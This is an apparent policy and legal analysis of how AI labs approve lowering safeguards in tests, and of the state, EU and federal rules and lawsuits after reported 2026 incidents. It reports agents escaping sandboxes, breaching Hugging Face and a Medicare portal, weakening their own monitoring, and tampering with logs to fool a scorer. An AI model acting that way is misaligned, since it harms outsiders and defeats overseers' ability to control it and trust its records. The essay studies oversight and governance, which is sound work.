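Responders may occasionally need to loosen a safeguard quickly, for example to analyze an attack using a model without its normal refusals. A second person with authority could give permission by phone, lasting a few hours at most, and both could write down their reasons the next day. The permission should end automatically if they don't.

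Approval after the fact is a weak check because refusing it seems wasteful once the results exist. A late refusal needs consequences, such as barring the team from using the results until an independent reviewer has examined the run. The laboratory should also count its late approvals, because a team that has an emergency every week probably needs a better standing approval or a more realistic schedule.

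### False alarms and the pressure to restart

Monitoring and pauses are expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers, and it said securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays". These costs are visible every day, unlike the breaches that pauses prevent.

A laboratory should still tolerate many false alarms, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an unnecessary pause costs $50,000 and an unchecked breach costs $20 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if more than about one alarm in 400 is real. But much of the damage from a breach falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face. If the laboratory bears a tenth of the damage, $2 million, and ignores the rest, it will pause only when at least one alarm in 41 is real. A laboratory acting in its own interest could therefore choose a default that exposes outsiders to too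 much risk.

Better monitors would reduce unnecessary pauses, and staff can limit each pause to the affected run when the evidence allows it. Raising the alarm threshold also reduces interruptions, but the people waiting for the run to finish should not make that change.

Competition adds to the pressure. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases but "neither is stopping". Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training for several weeks.

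The conduct of OpenAI and Anthropic does not suggest that commercial pressure always decides the outcome. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release, and thezvi thought this left Anthropic with a clear lead. He suggested that Anthropic hold back its next top model until the end of the year unless a rival caught up, so that OpenAI would not fall behind because it had been careful.

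Both companies have asked for common rules that would reduce this penalty. Anthropic wants a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, OpenAI has proposed that developers show their safeguards are adequate before their models cross agreed capability thresholds. It wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but has not settled the threshold or the requirements for passing.

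## What do laws and official guidance require to be written down?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and the European Union covers them in its AI Act. None of the provisions described below requires a developer to record who agreed to lower a safeguard for a particular test, or to get an independent review of that decision. The provisions require general policies, reports after serious incidents and, in Illinois from 2028, yearly audits. Voluntary guidance that three US agencies published in October 2026 comes closest, recommending a risk assessment and senior approval before a run starts.

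### California's SB 53

New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. SB 53 covers developers of "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Many of its duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

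A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk, review the framework every year, and comply with it. Two of the ten required subjects concern internal work: how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The framework could cover both subjects without saying who may switch off a classifier.

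The law requires a company to follow its published framework. If the framework requires a security team to approve every safeguard reduction, a test without that approval breaks the law, and the company could face a penalty of up to $1 million. A company whose framework has no such rule doesn't face this risk, so developers have a reason to keep their published frameworks general and put detailed rules in internal procedures.

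Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm an agent might cause by breaking into one outside company would often fall below that threshold.

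A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, but the definition of deployment excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation. A developer can therefore give an outside tester a new model with reduced safeguards before publishing anything about it. The exclusion probably also covers contractors such as Anthropic's, whose conversations helped train its models.

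SB 53 sets only one fixed record-keeping period. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years. This rule would not stop a laboratory from deleting an internal approval the day after a test.

An employee who reports an unapproved test may have some protection. Developers may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if those staff have reasonable cause to believe, and report, that there is a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to a manager with authority over them, the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to whoever made the report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter.

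These protections might not cover an engineer who builds test environments, because that engineer might not count as responsible for managing such risks. California's general whistleblower law still applies. The lack of approval for a test is itself a violation only if the company's framework required approval.

### When California requires an incident report

The California Legislature defined four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two involve death or injury, either after someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) or after a developer loses control of a model. The third is harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation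 designed to bring out that behavior does not count.

The Hugging Face breach caused no reported deaths or injuries, and nobody has suggested damage close to $1 billion, so it would probably count only under the fourth definition. The exception for evaluations might not apply, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But OpenAI would still have to conclude that its agents had deceived it and that catastrophic risk had materially increased, and both are matters of judgment. OpenAI later reported that agents had weakened their own monitoring, which may come closer to meeting the definition.

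A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Because the period starts at discovery, a breach may still go unnoticed for months. The reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. It does not have to cover which safeguards were off or who had approved their removal.

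### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It originally defined large developers by computing power, but lawmakers replaced that test with California's $500 million revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

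New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. An imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens this to 24 hours, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The state's Department of Financial Services receives the reports and may pass them to the attorney general. The department will also publish an annual report from 2028. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, New York's incident reports must cover the same four items as California's, including whether the incident involved internal use. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so a company whose systems were damaged by an AI agent can't sue under it.

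Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law when its governor signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026. Its main addition to the earlier state laws is a compulsory independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits do not start until 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

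The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final law, would require a large developer to hire an auditor every year. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and payment could not depend on the findings. The auditor would have access to all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer could restrict copying or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises.

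Under that version, the auditor would report whether the developer had substantially complied with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The report would explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls and whether the senior staff responsible for them had enough authority. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

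An audit like this would not review a safeguard reduction before a test, but it could still give a laboratory a good reason to keep authorization records. If the framework requires approval for each reduction, an auditor can ask for a sample of approvals and compare them with the tests that ran. Without such a rule, the auditor could criticize the internal controls but would have no specific commitment to check.

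The engrossed version also requires the developer to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. That period is hard to apply to a model the company never releases. The enacted law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, excludes from its definition of deployment giving a model to a third party mainly for research, development or evaluation, so a model that goes only to outside testers would never count as deployed.

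California lawmakers have also considered bills on outside review of AI developers. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organizations to certify developers' safety practices, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill would have required a laboratory to record its decisions about individual tests.

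### The EU's rules and models that stay inside the company

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model and document its adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model's security, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

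These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to write a risk framework, give the Commission a report on each model, and define who is responsible for managing systemic risks. They also agree to keep the main documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and incident records for at least five. A first incident report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure,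 five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harms.

The chapter also directs signatories to bring out a model's full capabilities when they evaluate it. Laboratories lower safeguards mainly for this purpose. A company documenting its methods might well mention that the classifiers were off, but the chapter does not require a named person to approve that setting before the test.

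It is doubtful whether the incident duties apply to a model used only inside a company. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Recital 97, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, says the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

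OpenAI never intended to release the research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so it would have a strong argument that the AI Act did not require an incident report about that model, however serious the breach was.

The EU AI Act may still cover some internal testing. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use, and the code's safety chapter covers the model's whole life cycle, which begins with the main pre-training run under the Commission's guidelines. This suggests that a provider cannot ignore what happened during testing once it puts the model on the market. The argument is weaker for a prototype that never reaches the market.

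The exemption in recital 97 also has limits. A laboratory that uses an unreleased model to build or test its commercial products may struggle to show that this work is not essential to what it sells. A model already on the EU market remains on the market even when the laboratory tests it without classifiers. The gap is therefore widest for experimental models that stay inside the company, where laboratories may also have the fewest safeguards.

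California's law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, not by its release, so it does not have the same gap. The state's incident form also includes a question about internal use. The obstacle in California is the law's high threshold for harm.

### The October guidance

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in "super intelligence training and evaluation". According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order had required federal agencies to use "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and documents other than statutes. The term therefore does not mean that a system is more intelligent than people.

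The guidance targets the kind of test in which the 2026 breaches occurred. The Vanguard USA quotes CISA as saying that the guidance particularly concerns unreleased, cutting-edge agents "with reduced safeguards" and other non-public, high-risk systems.

A **control incident** occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be explicit or implicit, as long as the operator meant them to define the task or preserve human oversight. The incident does not have to affect anyone outside the company. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, the agencies treat its actions as instructed.

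A **near-miss** is a situation that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. This category is useful for safeguard reductions because it can cover a dangerous setup before an agent exploits it. For example, a laboratory that finds an open internet connection in a supposedly sealed sandbox has probably had a near-miss, even if no agent used it.

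The table applies California's definition and the agencies' definitions to several events. The results are based on plain readings of the texts, and a regulator might reach different conclusions.

| Event | Critical safety incident in California? | Control incident or near-miss? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet without permission in May | Probably not, without injury or proven deception | Control incident |
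| The Hugging Face breach in July | Only if deception of OpenAI materially increased catastrophic risk | Control incident |
| A tester finds an open connection before any agent uses it | No | Near-miss |
| Anthropic's contractors use models without biological classifiers | No, because Anthropic found no resulting harm | Probably neither, because people made the requests |

The NSA's press release (2026) described control incidents more narrowly, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A laboratory relying on this wording might dismiss an escape that affected only its own research environment, and so leave out the sort of early warning that OpenAI had in May.

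The ten practices cover an incident from preparation to public reporting. The last column shows the written material a laboratory would produce by following them, based partly on the summary in National Law Review.

| Stage | Practices | Written material |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff and organizational readiness | Control policy, instructions on each agent's scope, risk assessment, severity scale |
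| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Protecting the monitors | Each agent's security boundary and permitted actions, results of attacks on the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting evidence; 6. Stopping unwanted activity | Time-stamped logs, copies of the model and its environment, findings |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before work resumes | Recovery decision, remaining risk, review of the incident |
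| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Timelines and transcripts for those affected, official reports, public account |

Several of the preparatory practices would directly limit what a test team could do. The agencies recommend giving an agent access only to what its task requires and restricting communication between agents to intended channels. They also recommend using each piece of infrastructure only once where possible, which would have prevented OpenAI's agents from using their message board.

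The agencies want people and AI systems to attack the controls before a laboratory uses them, but they would allow AI attackers only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems. They also want laboratories to hold drills, define how they score an incident's severity, and give outsiders a way to report incidents.

The guidance's risk assessment and leadership approval come closest to an authorization record. Both are supposed to happen before training, evaluation or deployment starts, so the guidance, unlike the state laws, covers the decision to begin a particular run or group of runs. A laboratory that followed it would have to consider the test as actually set up, including any missing classifiers.

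Even so, a laboratory could follow this advice without fully recording how it lowered safeguards. Leaders might approve a group of runs based on a general assessment with the words "safeguards off" but no list of the barriers, expiry date or record of dissent. National Law Review mentions a documented decision for recovery, but not for the first start. The guidance also recommends that independent external auditors and evaluators assess controls, monitoring and detection. They would examine how well the protections work rather than approve each change to them.

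The agencies are more specific about evidence. After an incident, laboratories should preserve the model's weights, intermediate checkpoints, test environments and network logs as far as the investigation requires. They should also keep records of actions that a safeguard blocked. These show what the agent was trying to do and which safeguards were still working, which could help a reviewer judge whether removing another safeguard had been reasonable.

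Tamper-resistant logs made during every run protect evidence better than preserving it only after an incident. A breach can go unnoticed for months, as at Anthropic, and a laboratory may have deleted the transcripts by then. The authorization record could set a retention period before the test starts, with a longer one for tests that remove several barriers.

Keeping more evidence also creates risks. According to MeriTalk, participants in NIST's May workshop pointed out that prompts, outputs and records of tool use may contain sensitive information. A laboratory investigating a breach might end up storing personal data that its agent took from someone else. Restricting access and setting a deletion date would reduce this problem, but the laboratory would have to suspend deletion during an investigation.

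### Outsiders' place in the guidance

The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate agents, but most of the outsiders that agents harmed or contacted in 2026 did neither. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga argues that this leaves those outsiders exposed. He counted roughly 30 reports of unauthorized agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. In about half of them, an agent reached an outside party.

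He has a commercial interest in persuading companies to improve their security, and he does not itemize his higher estimate of more than 80 cases. But his argument about missing evidence does not depend on that estimate. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, and Google took about four months to confirm another that affected three companies. An organization that keeps its logs for 90 days would have six days to save the earliest evidence after a notice as late as OpenAI's, and would already have lost it after a delay as long as Google's.

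The guidance does tell laboratories to notify outside organizations whose systems their agents compromised or exploited, including those that were not the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with those organizations' responders. The channel for outside reports could also help, because Hugging Face noticed its intruder before OpenAI realized that its own agents were responsible.

However, outsiders have no part in the decision that exposes them to risk. A test team may lower a safeguard after considering only the laboratory's own systems, and not the harm an escaped agent could do to others. The agencies could recommend that each risk assessment describe possible harm to third parties, and that the laboratory prepare a way to contact them. Outsiders could not realistically approve every test, since nobody knows in advance whose systems an escaped agent will reach.

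The Mitiga executive also criticizes excluding actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions. The exclusion helps investigators distinguish between an agent that departs from its instructions and one that follows an attacker's, but the damage may be the same for the organization whose server the agent enters. The NIST, NSA and CISA definitions do not prevent that organization from treating the event as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which may have separate reporting rules.

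### Federal promises and proposals

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. Six technology companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. An auditor could reasonably ask how a company approves safeguard reductions, but the accord deals with oversight of the company as a whole, and no court can enforce it. A company that lowered a safeguard without approval would risk embarrassment and perhaps objections from its auditor.

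An earlier executive order, from June, set up a voluntary process for the government to test advanced models for hacking ability. Developers would give the government access to a model 30 days before releasing it to other organizations, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). A draft of the order had set this period at 90 days. The order bars agencies from using it to create a mandatory approval process. Because the review is tied to release, it would come after many of the riskiest internal tests, and a prototype that the company never releases might never be reviewed.

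A pending Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. Like the state laws, it would apply only after something had gone wrong.

The October practices could gain some legal force indirectly. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident reporting rules if the federal standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose this option would break state law if it failed to follow the federal standard. The October practices would probably not qualify as they stand, because reports of control incidents to NIST and NSA are voluntary. The engrossed Illinois bill would accept a federal substitute only if the substitute also required independent audits.

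NIST's notice, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists planned updates to its incident response guidelines and new resources on monitoring, evidence and the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users. NIST is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk, but has set no deadlines. That part could include a standard authorization record for auditors in Illinois and elsewhere to check.

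### Duties compared

| Instrument | Record or review of a particular safeguard reduction? | Main written duties and record-keeping | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No, unless the developer's own framework requires it | Published framework; summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months; incident reports within 15 days; unredacted information kept for five years | $1 million per violation |
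| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No general requirement | Incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | No; an auditor may check approvals that the framework promises | Framework and yearly audit; in the engrossed version, the audit report kept while a model is deployed plus five years | $1 million, then $3 million |
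| EU AI Act and code of practice, duties since August 2025 | No separate approval; evaluations need documentation | Risk framework, model reports and incident reports; under the code, main documents kept for ten years and incident records for five | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, October 2026 | Partly: risk assessment and leadership's approval before runs | Evidence kept as far as an investigation requires; recovery decision and remaining risk recorded | None; voluntary |
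| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Internal controls, outside auditor and board committee | None; voluntary |

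## Why do informal decisions create legal exposure?

A laboratory that lowers a safeguard informally may not break any record-keeping rule, but regulators, shareholders and injured outsiders can still demand an explanation. The company then has to show what its staff knew and why they went ahead. Most of the relevant law comes from other fields, such as shipping, food and aviation. California has sued OpenAI over its internal testing, but no court had ruled on the allegations as of November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

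### The official inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is investigating the whole industry. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation extends to METR, which examined the Hugging Face breach. *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (Infobae, 2026) describes the later steps. Separately, 15 state attorneys general signed a letter, which the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office summarizes in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

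| Inquiry | What officials want | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies | On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each; on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives; by 4 November it had announced no legal action against either |
| California attorney general | Details of every incident in which OpenAI lost control of agents | Served a subpoena in late September and sued on 16 November |
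| Attorneys general of 15 other states | Preservation of all relevant evidence, protection for whistleblowers, and a halt to the tests until OpenAI shows they are safe | Sent their letter in August |
| Senator Hawley's subcommittee | OpenAI's reasons for continuing to test | Set a deadline of 1 October for answers |
| Australian parliamentary hearings | An account of how OpenAI's agents got into a Medicare portal | OpenAI had told the government on 10 September |

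OpenAI learned in August that its agents had accessed the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the government at least ten days later, and possibly as many as 40. Some delay is reasonable while staff confirm what an agent did and which data it saw, but a notice can also be delayed because nobody is responsible for sending it. With a dated note of who was handling the notice and what they were waiting for, OpenAI could show which of these happened.

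### Negligence and known warnings

To win a negligence case, an injured party generally has to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused its loss. Foreseeability matters because the law does not expect people to guard against dangers they had no reason to anticipate. A company that was warned of a danger will find it much harder to argue that it had no reason to anticipate it.

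American judges sometimes weigh the burden of a precaution against the risk it would have removed, using a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand wrote that leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss.

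Suppose stopping a test for a day costs $50,000 and a breach would cause $20 million in damage. If the chance of a breach that day is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $2,000, so continuing is reasonable. Then an alert shows that agents are misusing a shared service, and the chance rises to 1 in 100. The expected loss is now $200,000, four times the cost of stopping. The formula includes the full damage to outsiders.

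A plaintiff could make this argument without finding any internal estimate. OpenAI's own report shows that staff let a run continue after the alert of 27 June, but not why. If they had checked something that reassured them, a note from that day would be good evidence of reasonable care. Without one, OpenAI would have to rely on its employees' memories, perhaps years later, and a jury might doubt testimony that helped their employer. The plaintiff would still have the burden of proof, so a missing record would not establish negligence by itself.

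Evidence that harm was foreseeable can come from outside the test. According to The Stack, the OpenAI engineer who described overzealous models in a July talk also said there that secure sandboxes had to take priority over performance. A plaintiff could cite the talk to show that OpenAI understood the danger, while OpenAI could cite it to show that its engineers took isolation seriously.

A company can also argue that it followed common practice, which is useful evidence but not conclusive. Anthropic described running without cyber safeguards as standard for cybersecurity evaluations, and the UK AI Security Institute said that open internet access was common. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still found the owners at fault because a whole industry can be slow to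 adopt a sensible precaution.

The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA may influence what courts regard as reasonable. Lawyers writing in National Law Review predict that the practices will become the benchmark for judging how companies design and deploy AI, although the agencies say the document is not legal guidance. If the lawyers are right, a company that started a run without a risk assessment or senior approval would have to explain why it ignored published government advice.

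Plaintiffs can also generally use a company's own words against it, so they could cite OpenAI's statement that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". However, American courts generally do not allow plaintiffs to use later safety improvements as proof that earlier conduct was negligent, so a laboratory does not have to leave a network open to avoid appearing to admit fault.

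Some victims might recover little, even with good evidence. In 2019 the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a gas leak recover purely financial losses in negligence, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. If an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, most of the company's loss may be what it spends on staff time and investigators. It is uncertain whether a California court would treat that spending as damage to property or as a purely financial loss.

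### Safety claims and actual practice

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The consultant Brinsa (2026) explains in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that a company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. He thinks a sales presentation might count as advertising if it promises a business customer that agents run in contained environments, though a prompt telling a model that it has no internet access does not.

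The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. This is a particular problem when safeguards are removed informally, because the people who write public statements may not know about the change. For example, Anthropic's February Risk Report listed classifiers that were not running for its contractors, and the people who wrote the report probably believed it. A current list of exceptions would have let them check. It is untested whether a technical risk report, which few consumers read, counts as a claim to consumers.

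Unfairness is harder to prove. The FTC must show that a practice caused or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Most of the known damage from the 2026 tests fell on companies and public bodies. But according to Brinsa, OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had posted on outside websites 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded. Those posts give the FTC a more direct connection to consumers.

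The closest precedent is the FTC's case against the Wyndham hotel group. Hackers broke into Wyndham's computer systems three times in 2008 and 2009, and the FTC accused the company of poor security and of overstating its protections. In 2015 a federal appeals court confirmed that the FTC could treat inadequate cybersecurity as an unfair practice. It added that, at least after the second attack, Wyndham should have realized that a court might find its security inadequate. The FTC could make a similar argument about a laboratory that kept testing after its agents had escaped, although Wyndham's case involved outside criminals and the theft of customers' payment card data.

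The prompt may become important evidence. Infobae reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Reuters that logs showed the AI systems following instructions instead of acting on their own. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has described the Hugging Face attack as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". OpenAI's technical report omits the prompt, so outsiders cannot judge which description is more accurate. A record of the exact prompt and the test's limits would help settle this.

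The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5. It can seek an order controlling the company's future conduct, often for 20 years, and can then seek fines if the company breaks the order. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring substantial costs and changes to the design of its models. Once its shares trade publicly, investors will also be able to sue over misleading statements about safety.

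### California's claims against OpenAI

California's case also relies on comparing a company's words with its practice. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public of robust monitoring and secure test environments while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", meaning it believes them but has not yet proved them.

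If OpenAI had a policy requiring approval or monitoring for such tests, a missing record would make it hard to show that staff had followed it. If it had no such policy, the state could argue that nobody was properly overseeing the tests. A company in this position is better off with a modest rule that its staff follow and can prove they followed than with a strict one they ignore.

The state also calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, it argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. An authorization record covers both sides of that comparison because it includes the reason for the test and the systems an agent could still reach. OpenAI can defend the general value of knowing what its models can do, but a record would let it show that someone had weighed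 the value of the specific test against its risks.

*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices the state is suing over. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The complaint names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000.

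A court could count violations differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of medical implants. The penalties were that large because the trial judge had counted many thousands of individual communications as violations. Even so, the court-ordered changes could affect OpenAI more than the penalties, because the changes might limit how it tests its next models.

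OpenAI told reporters that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. It pointed to its technical report, the independent report it commissioned and its notices to affected organizations. These are relevant to how OpenAI behaved after the breach, but they provide little evidence of whether it was careful in May and June.

### What directors are supposed to know

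OpenAI's main company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Delaware law lets shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Under the standard from the 1996 *Caremark* decision, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports important information to them, and they must not consciously ignore its warnings. Most of these suits fail because shareholders have to show bad faith.

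*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception, partly because the company's minutes showed no regular board discussion of food safety. Blue Bell, which made only ice cream, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received repeated reports of contamination. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because the facts suggested that the directors had made no real effort to oversee the company's most important risk.

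In 2021 another Delaware court let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss it. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million and the Blue Bell case also settled, so neither court held a trial on whether the directors were liable.

These decisions do not require a board to approve every safeguard reduction, but it would need to know roughly how often staff lower safeguards, which tests have gone wrong and whether anyone restarted work over an objection. Staff cannot easily compile that information if teams make these choices in conversation.

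A shareholder would still have trouble applying *Caremark* to OpenAI. The company has a safety and security committee, so it would be hard to claim that the board had no reporting system. It would also be hard to claim that directors ignored the warnings of May and June if nobody had passed the warnings on to them. Informal handling may therefore protect directors from that second claim, but it also gives shareholders a reason to argue that the reporting system existed only on paper.

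The SolarWinds case suggests that courts might be reluctant to go further. Russian hackers used the company's software to reach many of its customers, and in 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim that its directors had neglected cybersecurity. The judge held that poor oversight of a business risk was not enough without bad faith. Laboratories now have legal safety duties, including California's requirement to follow their own published frameworks, so a future case about a breach of those duties might look more like Blue Bell's.

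Senior executives also have a duty of oversight. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge ruled that officers must watch for serious problems in their own areas and report them upward. So a head of research who approved a restart could face questions that a director who never heard about it would not.

### Evidence that disappears

A company also needs to keep the evidence it has. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information for a lawsuit it is in or should have expected, and the lost information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss hurts the other side, the judge can order measures to make up for it. The harshest measures, such as telling the jury to presume that the missing information was unfavorable, require a finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of it.

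The rule does not punish a company for never writing a decision down, but people often make informal decisions in chat messages, which count as evidence. In litigation over Google's app store, a federal judge found in 2023 that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats, many of which the software deleted after 24 hours. He later told the jury it could infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google's case.

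OpenAI should probably have expected lawsuits once it learned on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The 15 attorneys general removed most of the doubt in their August letter, which demanded that OpenAI preserve all potentially relevant documents, data and communications. Anthropic did not find its January breach until August. If it had deleted the transcripts before then under an ordinary schedule, a court would probably not have punished it, but the best evidence of what happened would have been lost.

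Rule 37(e) applies in federal courts. California filed its case in a state court, which has its own rules on lost evidence.

The rule was not written with AI agents in mind. Forlini reported that METR and Redwood found OpenAI's agents had run a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. The tampering was meant to fool the automated scorer, but altered logs could also mislead a court. A judge might ask whether the company had taken reasonable steps to keep its logs out of the agents' reach, which would be harder to answer if the company already knew its agents tampered with logs. National Law Review advises companies to decide before an incident how to resolve conflicts between preserving evidence and deleting personal data.

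### Who takes the blame inside the company

If a laboratory has not said who may decide to continue a test, the decision falls to whoever is on call. On-call engineers often have the least information and time, and may not know that they are accepting a risk on the company's behalf. OpenAI's on-call staff may have been in this position in June.

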